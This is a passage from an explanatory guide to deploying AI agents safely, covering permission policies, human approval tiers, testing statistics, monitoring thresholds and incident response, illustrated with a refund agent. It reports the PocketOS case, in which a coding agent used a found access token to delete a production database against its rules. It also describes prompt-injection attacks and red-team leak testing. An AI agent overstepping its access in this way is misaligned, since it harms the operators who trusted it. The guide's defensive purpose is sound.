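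Mistakes like these accounted for only 1.8% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. In more than 80% of the failures on each benchmark, telling a malicious action from a legitimate one required understanding its meaning. If the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, code can check whether the agent writes to the right file, but not whether it has changed a rejection into a recommendation. Sapien can use a language model for such checks, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker would fool that model too.

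### Rules taken from documents

Organisations have often already written down what an agent should and shouldn't do, for instance in its design documents. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses a language model to extract these rules, sort them into permitted and prohibited inputs and outputs, and turn them into instructions for a second model. The second model checks each input and output while the agent runs. Unlike Conseca, Progent and Sapien, the system uses a language model to enforce the rules, so a persuasive text could fool that model as well as the agent.

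Kholkar and Ahuja tested it on two real company projects, a personnel assistant and a tool for a security team. Security engineers wrote the correct rules for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of them for the personnel assistant and 19.4% for the security tool. The other three models found between 2.8% and 17.8%. Kholkar and Ahuja then tested enforcement with 100 inputs and 100 outputs per project. GPT-4o judged 73% of the inputs and 71% of the outputs correctly for the personnel assistant, and slightly fewer for the security tool.

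Kholkar and Ahuja consider the check highly effective as a first line of defence, though it is wrong about a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors let something harmful through and how many blocked something harmless. A company whose document agent can reach salary tables shouldn't depend on this check, especially when the file store can enforce the same limit exactly. The extraction step is more useful, as long as nobody treats its output as a complete list. Security engineers requested changes to both generated policies before deployment, though Kholkar and Ahuja say the changes were minor and the system saved the team time.

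### What people still have to decide

A model cannot infer from the request "refund order 48213" how much the shop is willing to lose. Tiffany and colleagues say that the need for confirmation depends on whether an action is reversible and how much risk the user tolerates, and that neither follows from the request alone. They leave approval of permitted but risky actions to a separate step after Sapien's check. The organisation therefore has to set the limits on amounts, the excluded data classes and the list of destinations, and these should apply to every task.

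Progent supports such standing rules, but their wording matters. It checks the organisation's rules first and uses the task's policy only if none of them matches. If the shop writes "allow refunds up to €200", a refund of €500 doesn't match, so the task's policy decides and may allow it. A refund of €150 does match, so it goes through even during a task that has nothing to do with refunds. The shop should write "forbid refunds above €200" instead, because a task's policy can't override a prohibition.

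People also have to check the generated policies, though not every one. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, warns of consent exhaustion, in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. A company could review the policies for its riskiest tools and a sample of the rest. Conseca's written reasons help, but a reviewer should compare each reason with its rule. "Only reply to colleagues" is a good reason, but a rule that only looks for "@work.com" in the address also accepts "@work.com.example.net". Sapien puts no limit on an argument that the policy doesn't mention, so the reviewer should also look for arguments the policy leaves out. Running old, legitimate tasks against a new policy also helps, since a rule that blocks them is probably too strict.

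Checking the policy won't solve the problem of vague requests. If an inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Sapien doesn't ask which one the user means, although Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding this later. Until then, users have to name the person or order precisely.

Access is hardest to set automatically when a task's needs become clear only partway through. If an employee tells an assistant to do everything on a shared to-do list, the tools it will need aren't known until it reads the list. Conseca's policy writer isn't allowed to read the list, so it can't predict the right permissions. Progent treats the new permissions as an expansion of access and asks for approval. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and, once the assistant has fetched the list, generates rules from its contents. Filling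 the gap took 74 to 196 seconds, depending on the model.

The gap is only as safe as the task list, because anyone in the company who can edit the list can give the assistant tasks without needing a prompt injection. The organisation therefore has to decide which sources may assign work. A list that only the employee can edit would be acceptable, and so might a manager's emails if the mail system verifies the sender. A customer's email shouldn't count. If a customer asks the refund agent to refund her order and change her delivery address, the agent should pass the address change to the customer-service team. It has no tool for changing addresses, and an email from a stranger is no reason to give it one.

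## Setting autonomy and human approval

A permission either allows a refund or forbids it. Some refunds fall in between, because the agent should pay them only after somebody has looked at the claim. The deployer has to decide which actions need this check, who makes it, and what happens when nobody is available. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does | What this means for the refund agent |
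|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | Someone confirms each order lookup and each payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Someone confirms each payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or helps after a failure | Someone confirms payments above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit later | Someone reads the log the next morning |

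One agent can work at several levels, depending on the action.

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Before launching its IT-support agent, the automation firm Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the action at each step. The last criterion matters because requiring approval from someone who can't judge the action only delays it.

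About 60% of tickets are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who made the request confirms it, without involving an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample "biweekly". Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, are moderately serious and only partly reversible. The agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The remaining 10% include production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions, and the agent doesn't handle them. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

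The scheme is clear enough to copy, but two of its boundaries need care. An engineer can reverse a password reset, but if an impostor requested it, the impostor would also be the person confirming it and could read what is in the account before the reversal. The agent may handle access requests but not permission changes, although granting access usually changes somebody's permissions, so a company that copies the tiers has to define the difference. IMDA reports that the agent saved Dayos $121,000 a year in software licences, but gives no figures for wrong resets or rejected fixes.

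### CodeBuddy's default approval points

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, requires approval for some types of action and not others. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or make network requests. For outside tools, rules determine whether the agent may proceed, must ask or must refuse. Users and organisations can loosen the defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to production systems.

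In Tencent's CodeBuddy, an approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while an approval for a shell command is permanent for that command or project. This is strange, since a shell command can do more damage than most edits. Tencent compensates with monitoring that can override an earlier approval. For example, a developer might permanently allow a command that downloads documentation from a certain address. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer again.

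CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, it explains that a long database command will make a compressed copy and leave the original unchanged, and it states where it will save the copy. This helps a developer who can't easily read the command. But the explanation is in the first person and apparently comes from the agent itself, so an injection that misleads the agent could also make the explanation misleading.

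Reading files is the only dangerous thing the document agent does, so the company shouldn't give it free access to files, as CodeBuddy has, without other safeguards. Requiring approval for each file wouldn't help. The company should instead run the agent without approvals and rely on the file store's access rights and the weekly log review.

### Amounts for the refund agent

For the shop, the answers to Dayos's questions depend on the refund amount. The shop can absorb a mistaken refund of €15 but would notice one of €180, and it may not get either back. A customer-service employee can judge a claim reasonably well if she sees the order, the carrier's tracking record and the customer's earlier claims.

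Suppose the shop receives 30 valid-looking refund requests on a normal day. Of these, 28 are for €50 or less and average €15, one is for between €50 and €200, and one is for more. It could use these settings:

| Refund | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Up to €50 | The agent, up to €600 a day in total |
| Over €50 and up to €200 | The agent proposes, an employee approves |
| Any amount up to €200, if it is the customer's third claim in a year or the €600 has run out | The agent proposes, an employee approves |
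| Over €200 | An employee, who pays by hand |

If each approval takes two minutes, confirming all 29 refunds of up to €200 would take almost an hour a day. With these settings, approvals normally take a few minutes a day. The automatic refunds total about €420, which leaves about €180 of the €600 daily allowance. After Christmas, the allowance may run out by noon, and honest customers will have to wait unless the shop raises it for January.

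The shop needs the €600 allowance because a fraudster who discovers the €50 limit will ask for €49. The overall limit of €1,500 a day would let him collect 30 such refunds, but the allowance stops him after 12. With a review every morning, the allowance reduces the most he can take without fooling an employee from €3,000 to €1,200.

He might also split a claim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they handle agents' requests, recommends letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, if an employee rejects a refund of €120, the agent might propose three refunds of €40, each small enough to go through automatically. The payment system should therefore apply the limits to the total refunded on each order, and block further refunds on an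 order once an employee has rejected one.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. The employee should see facts that come straight from the order database and the carrier, because the customer's email may have misled the agent that writes the summary. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when nobody can be reached. A €120 refund requested on Saturday night then waits until someone is at work. This is annoying for the customer but safer than paying automatically when nobody has replied for an hour.

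### The PocketOS deletion

These rules help only if the payment system enforces them. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, with one call that took nine seconds.

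Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, but they agree on the main events. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* includes some of Crane's later comments.

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent found a token | The same | Agreed |
| Confirmation | The programming interface asked for none | It deleted at once, with no undo | Agreed |
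| Token | Railway offered no way to limit what tokens can do | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice wasn't obvious | Disputed |
| Backups | Gone with the volume; the latest usable copy was three months old | They only looked unavailable, and Railway keeps others elsewhere | Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the newer data |

The reason for the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because it was written after the deletion, in reply to an angry customer, and IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes while working may not explain its actions faithfully.

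Crane also doesn't say which approval mode he had chosen in Cursor, so we can't tell from his account whether a different one would have stopped the deletion. As of August, Cursor offered three modes. One runs everything without approval, one runs only listed actions without approval, and one sends riskier calls to a classifier, a model that labels them safe or unsafe.

The mismatch is clearer on Railway's side. Its dashboard made users confirm the deletion of a whole project and let them undo a volume deletion for 48 hours. Its API had neither safeguard for volumes, because Railway had designed it for scripts, which people normally write and check beforehand. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that chooses its own calls. Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions apparently told the agent not to take destructive steps unasked, but nothing at Railway enforced those instructions.

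The shop could make the same mistake if its payment provider asks for confirmation on its website but not when software requests a payment. The shop can check by using the agent's account to request a €60 refund without approval. If the refund goes through, the approval point doesn't work.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour undo to its programming interface. A delay like this can sometimes replace approval. If the shop's payment system held automatic refunds until after the morning review, the reviewer could cancel a false one before the money left. Honest customers would wait up to a day longer, but nobody would have to approve each refund.

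### Too many requests

If a company responds to an incident like this by requiring approval for everything, users may start letting the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

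Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest set of figures. Users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But when the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. They may simply prefer another plan, but the rejections at least suggest that they read the plans.

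Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what was being measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that testers caught, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

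The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature of its own product. The experiment still weakens the idea that fewer prompts would solve the problem. Fatigue may explain why the share of dangerous commands testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but even the fresher testers missed about five in six.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends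 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Other ways to reduce approval requests have drawbacks too. A sandbox confines an agent to an isolated environment where it can do little harm, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration. Users can also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. When asked, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

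This is a reason for the shop to use limits that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as the €600 allowance. Its employees will see perhaps one or two requests a day, so fatigue is unlikely to be their main problem. They also know more about refunds than a tester knows about somebody else's code, but they may still approve a well-written false claim.

### Checking the approvers

IMDA recommends measuring how often human reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers approve everything without thinking. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

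These numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the shop's employees see 30 requests a month and 2% are false claims, 55% of months will have no false claims. In those months, a perfect approver and an employee who approves everything would have the same record. Very short response times are more useful, because nobody can check a tracking record and earlier claims in two seconds. Longer times prove little, since the employee may have been on the phone, or may have waited before clicking because they knew the shop measures their speed.

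A low approval count doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A company that counted only rejected prompts would miss those interruptions.

Anthropic's experiment suggests a more direct test. The shop can occasionally add a fake claim to the approval queue, with the payment system set to pay nothing if an employee approves it. One a week gives about 50 results a year, enough to distinguish a team that catches most from one that catches few. The fake claims have to resemble real fraud, such as a third missing parcel at a new address, or the test will measure only whether employees notice absurd claims. If employees approve most of the fake claims, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help. The shop should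 first check whether the approval request shows the customer's earlier claims. Until the results improve, it can also lower the €200 ceiling so that fewer large refunds depend on this approval step.

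## Setting tests, monitoring and reassessment

Fake claims show whether employees are checking refunds properly, but the shop also needs to test the agent itself. IMDA suggests testing four things before launch: whether the agent completes its task, whether it follows the organisation's rules, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and how it handles errors and edge cases. To turn this into a test plan, the shop has to supply real cases, hostile inputs and pass marks. Its old emails are a good source of real cases because it knows how most of those claims turned out.

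| What to test | Cases for the refund agent | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 300 old requests with a known correct outcome | At least 95% correct, and at most three refunds the shop didn't owe |
| Following the rules | 100 requests that need an employee, such as a third claim in a year | The agent passes on every one |
| Using tools | The tool calls from all these runs | The agent always looks up the order first and never requests the same payment twice |
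| Coping with errors | 50 requests with the order database down, or with no order number | The agent never guesses an order |
| Resisting attacks | 100 different hostile emails, three runs each | No payment that the attacker asked for |

The pass marks differ because some mistakes are harder to reverse than others. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will complain, and an employee can correct the mistake, but money refunded wrongly usually can't be recovered.

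The hostile emails should cover every place where a stranger's text can reach the agent. That includes the photo of the broken vase, which may have writing in it, and the delivery note a customer typed when ordering. Some should contain only a convincing lie about a parcel, with no injection.

The payment system needs a different kind of test. It is ordinary software, so sending it the same request a hundred times would reveal little. Requests for €50.00 and €50.01 will show whether the limit works.

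For the document agent, the company could copy a test that IMDA describes. The consultancy Knovel Engineering checked for leaks in an internal agent that answers staff questions at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Knovel used seven user accounts and four domains of business data. It logged in with restricted accounts, used indirect questions to move step by step towards forbidden subjects, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. At the document agent's company, a tester with a sales account could ask how many desks each department will need next year, since the answer might reveal planned redundancies.

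IMDA recommends a test environment that resembles the real one, but warns against giving an agent access to real systems too early. An agent can also get that access by accident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, describes how a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The shop should therefore test with payment keys that can't move real money.

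### What a clean run of tests proves

The same email can lead to different tool calls on different runs, so IMDA advises running each test several times. How many runs are enough depends on how low a failure rate the shop wants to establish. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

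p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean runs, the bound is 2.95%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100. For a larger number of runs, *n*, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

A hundred test runs without a failure are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem. At 30 requests a day, a failure rate of 2.95% would mean almost one mistake a day. An attack that works 2.95% of the time would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and a fraudster can easily send 25 emails.

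The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. If the shop runs one email 100 times, it learns only about that email. Old requests are a fair sample of what honest customers send, at least until the shop changes what it sells, but a fraudster doesn't choose his emails at random. He looks for one that works, as the red-teamers did in CAISI's hijacking tests. The 300 attack runs in the plan also repeat each of 100 emails three times, and runs of the same email are not independent samples of what fraudsters might send. The runs show that the agent resists those 100 emails reasonably well, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

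Running the tests takes little effort compared with reading the results. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need 25 hours to read 300 runs. IMDA suggests checking structured tool calls with ordinary code and having a language model or a person assess the agent's reasoning. For the refund agent, code can compare each requested payment with the correct one, so a person only has to read the failures and a sample of the rest.

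### Google and the Singapore government

Google worked with GovTech, IMDA and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. The tests began in August 2025, lasted about four months and covered three possible government uses. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) reports promising results for all three.

In the first, the agent checked government websites. The testers had planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses, and the agent found them. Planting errors is useful because the testers then know what a correct result looks like.

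In the second, the agent tested the safety of chatbots by sending them prompts based on real attempts to make chatbots misbehave. It handled different languages and formats well, but it read the replies from screenshots and had trouble reproducing long ones accurately. The team also considered attacks specific to this agent. Because it has to talk to other companies' chatbots, an attacker could build a chatbot that replies with harmful instructions. In some tests, the agent opened arbitrary web addresses when told to.

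The third agent helped people apply for social assistance. It put irrelevant personal details into the application in what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases". The team had logged the agent's reasoning at each step, and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given. These findings suggested that the agent needed more specific instructions.

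IMDA and CSA describe these failures without giving rates, so another organisation can't use them to predict how often its own agent will fail, but it can use the same method. None of the three problems would have been obvious from a general list of agent risks, and each came from something specific to how the agent was used: long replies, a hostile chatbot and an application form.

### GovTech's phased rollout

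Since tests before launch leave much uncertain, IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually, by limiting who uses them, which tools they have and which systems they can reach. GovTech limited all three when it introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025. Only its own employees could use the assistants, because it could train this smaller group. Employees could use them only on non-critical systems that held less data, and couldn't connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to tools.

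During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, and tried out a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from an isolated environment. Red-teamers then attacked these safeguards to test them. GovTech added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA's May 2026 account, a second phase was beginning that would give access to developers at other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. Approved tools would also be added one at a time, starting with the design program Figma.

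GovTech found in the first phase that its isolated environments were too complicated for developers to set up, so for the second it switched to the sandboxes built into the coding tools. These also let agents run some commands without constantly asking for approval. Working in phases let GovTech find these problems while relatively few people depended on the tools. The account includes no figures on incidents, so it doesn't show that the phases prevented any harm.

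The refund agent can't start with trained users, because its users are customers. The shop can instead limit how much the agent pays out. In a first phase, the agent only proposes decisions, and employees decide every request before seeing the proposal, because they might otherwise simply agree with it. At 28 small requests a day, this gives the shop more than 300 comparisons after eleven days and takes roughly an hour a day. If the agent does well, the shop could allow automatic refunds up to €15, and later up to €50. These eleven days probably won't include many attacks, so the shop still needs the hostile emails.

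### Monitoring settings for the refund agent

Once the agent is paying refunds, the daily log review finds problems the next morning. Some alerts have to work faster. IMDA suggests setting thresholds, such as too many repeated tool calls in a given time, and deciding in advance what happens at each one. Its monitoring advice specifies neither how quickly somebody must be able to stop an agent nor how long to keep the records. The shop could choose these values:

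| Setting | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| What the log contains | The email and attachments, the order data the agent read, every tool call including refused ones, the payment, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools |
| What pauses payments automatically | A fifth automatic refund within ten minutes; three refused payments within an hour; a failure of the log |
| What sends somebody a message | The €600 daily allowance runs out |
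| Who can stop the agent | Anyone in customer service, and a named person at weekends |
| Who can restart it | The head of customer service or a deputy |
| How quickly | Automatic pause before the next payment; a person within 30 minutes during opening hours |
| How long records last | Six months for emails and attachments, 13 months for claims and payments |

If a fraudster sends all his emails at once, asking for €49 each time, the first alert stops him after four refunds, or €196. The alert should rarely affect honest customers, since 28 refunds spread over a day seldom include five within ten minutes. If the fraudster spaces his emails out, he can use up the €600 allowance. The payment system should then withhold the next day's allowance until somebody has looked at the alert, which cuts his maximum from €1,200 to €600 without requiring anyone to work at midnight. Two false refunds a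 day would trigger neither alert, so the morning reviewer has to notice them by comparing claims.

Pausing payments when the log fails follows a recommendation in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. Without such a rule, an attacker who disables the log can carry on unobserved.

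The alerts pause only payments because the shop still needs the agent to sort its mail. Microsoft publishes a similarly graded incident workflow, which calls for an immediate kill switch and network isolation in a critical incident. In a high-severity incident, responders disable the affected rule or tool, switch the agent to read-only mode if it has one, and review the last 24 hours of logs. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot observe and contain an AI system well may suspend far more than necessary.

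Ending the agent's program may not stop everything it has started. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw the same problem with agents that use many connected services, where isolating one computer may not be enough. The shop's stop button should therefore revoke the agent's permission to make payments and hold any payments still in the queue.

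People are often too slow for the first response. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the security company Elastic found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells monitoring software, and its figure is for attacks on networks, not refund fraud. But 30 minutes would still be too long if the shop relied on a person alone.

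Logs have to be kept long enough to cover the time before anyone notices that something went wrong. TechRadar calls 90 days typical and compares this with recent incidents at AI companies. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. With 90-day logs, those three companies might have had no evidence left. Six months would have been enough in all three cases. The shop needs to keep its claims records longer because it looks for a customer's third claim within a year.

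Keeping everything forever would cause other problems, since the emails contain personal data. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile preserving evidence with privacy duties and existing deletion schedules before an incident. The document agent's log should probably be kept only for a short period, because it shows who has been asking about redundancies, and the company has little reason to know that two years later.

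### Changes that reopen the assessment

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and inputs. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, because small changes in a complex system can have large effects. It mentions changes to the model or tools, the business, the law, and the agent's own performance. For the refund agent, five kinds of change matter most:

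| Change | Example | What the old tests no longer cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | Every decision the model makes, including its response to attacks |
| Tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | Attacks that redirect a parcel and then claim it never arrived |
| Data source | The agent reads product reviews | Instructions that strangers hide in reviews |
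| User group | The shop starts selling in Poland | Claims in Polish, and a carrier with different tracking records |
| Prompt | "Be generous to regular customers" | Which refunds the agent considers due |

A change's effects are hard to predict from its size. In the shopping-agent tests by Wang and colleagues, the same change of model made attacks much more successful in the NanoBrowser program but had little effect in BrowserUse. A team that had tested the change only in BrowserUse would have considered it harmless.

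IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, and a full one for model updates. A lighter review is sensible for a prompt that only sets the tone of an answer, but the refund agent's prompt defines when a refund is due, so adding five words to it can lose the shop more money than changing the model. The shop should sort changes by whether they can affect a payment. It doesn't have to repeat every test when the model changes, because the limits in the payment system are separate code and their test results remain valid.

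Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Japan AISI points out that an AI system's behaviour keeps changing through contact with real users, data and tools. A new fraud trick may be circulating, or the carrier may have reworded its delivery notices. A regular test can catch some of this. If the failure rate on ordinary requests has risen to 5%, then 60 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The shop could run 60 requests every Sunday night and check the results on Monday, using recent requests because old ones would miss the new wording.

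### The October 2026 incident practices

Tests and alerts won't prevent every incident, so the shop also needs a plan for what to do after one. The most detailed recent guidance is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. A shop with a refund agent is therefore quite different from the organisations the guidance is mainly meant for.

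The shop must first adapt the definition of an incident. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. However, they count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it, so the refund agent's worst plausible error falls outside the definition. The definition suits a laboratory that wants to know whether its model breaks rules without being told to. But the shop loses the money either way, and at first it won't know whether the agent misread an honest email or followed instructions in a malicious one, so it should use one procedure for both.

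The definition of a near-miss is easier to adopt. It covers events that caused no incident but presented a foreseeable risk of one. If the agent requests a €900 refund for a €90 order and the payment system refuses, the shop has learned that only the payment system prevented a loss.

Many of the practices carry over with smaller changes:

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What the shop can do |
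|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports | Practise stopping payments on a Saturday; give customers an address that a person reads |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network | Monitor the payment system and the agent's account, since the supplier may control the rest |
| Respond | Preserve model weights, environments, logs and refused actions; revoke credentials | Preserve the emails, the log and the version numbers; withdraw the right to pay |
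| Recover | Rebuild from verified versions; check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Restore the last approved prompt and tools; run the fraudster's email again |
| Report | Notify affected parties and the authorities; share lessons publicly | Tell affected customers, the payment provider and the model's supplier |

TechRadar criticises the detection stage for leaving out identity, meaning the accounts, access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga's co-founder has an interest in this point because the company works in this area, but the point applies to the refund agent. Even if only the supplier can see inside the model, the shop can always see what the agent's account did in the shop's own payment system. That record doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself.

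A single replay is not enough to test the recovery stage. ExecutiveGov notes that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. If the fraudster's email fools the agent in one run out of ten and the shop's correction does nothing, ten replays would still all come out clean 35% of the time. It would take 29 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%. The shop should also test variants of the email, because the fraudster will try them too.

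For a deployer, the least settled question is who does what when the agent, the model and the logs belong to different companies. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. Until NIST clarifies them, the shop has to ask its supplier how quickly it will report an incident, and give the supplier the address of someone who will read the warning.

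## Adapting to suppliers, connected agents and sector rules

How much a deployer has to ask of its supplier depends on how much of the agent it bought. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, application developers and deployers, and one organisation can have several of these roles. A shop that builds its own refund agent is both application developer and deployer, but it almost certainly still rents the model from a supplier.

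### Who can see and change what

The model developer can train the model to resist injections better and receives the emails the agent passes to the model, but it can't tell whether a parcel really went missing. The platform provider typically runs the agent's loop, stores its keys and keeps the log of tool calls. The application developer writes the instructions, connects the tools and decides which settings a buyer can change. The deployer may see little of how the agent works, but it knows what it sells, how much fraud it suffers and whether money has left its account. According to IMDA, the deployer also remains accountable for what the agent does, whoever built it.

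For the refund agent, the duties might divide like this. "Contract only" marks controls that the shop can demand from a supplier but can't operate itself.

| Control | Built in-house | Bought as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limits and checks against the order | Shop, in its payment system | Shop, in its payment system |
| Approval above €50 | Shop, in its payment system | Shop, in its payment system |
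| Withdrawing the right to pay | Shop | Shop |
| Instructions on when a refund is due | Shop | Contract only, apart from settings the supplier offers |
| Log of emails read and tools called | Shop | Contract only |
| Tests with hostile emails | Shop | Contract only, since the shop needs permission and a test copy |
| Storing and changing the agent's keys | Shop | Contract only, though the shop can cancel them |
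| Notice before the model changes | Contract only | Contract only |
| How long the model developer keeps emails | Contract only | Contract only, through the supplier |
| Notice of an incident at a supplier | Contract only | Contract only |

The shop keeps its strongest controls in both cases because they are part of its own payment system. If the supplier offers to handle payments too, the shop should hesitate, because it would lose those controls and have to rely on the supplier's contract, which may let it recover the money after a false refund but can't prevent one.

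IMDA recommends that contracts cover security, performance guarantees and data protection. It also suggests asking for keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access. A small shop can rarely rewrite a large supplier's standard terms. If something important is missing, IMDA suggests finding another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less to do. For example, the shop could let a bought agent propose refunds but not issue them until the supplier provides a usable log.

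Someone also has to act on what the supplier sends. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and the team that built the system watches for model changes so that users don't have to.

A company can end up with agents it never chose to buy. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that suppliers now build agents into everyday office software, so non-technical users get them by default. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, confines such agents to their own supplier's products unless it decides otherwise. According to IMDA, MSD reasons that a supplier will have tested its agent within its own product, but perhaps not on actions that involve another company's product. Under this rule, an assistant built into a file storage product could answer questions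 from the files but couldn't post the answers in another company's chat program.

### What organisations had to add to OpenClaw

With open-source software, the deployer can inspect and change everything but usually has no supplier to hold to a contract. OpenClaw, for example, is a free personal assistant that started as a hobby project and was released in November 2025. It takes instructions through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Slack. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) reports that by late April a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, including more than 100 of high severity and more than ten critical ones. Newer versions fix many of them.

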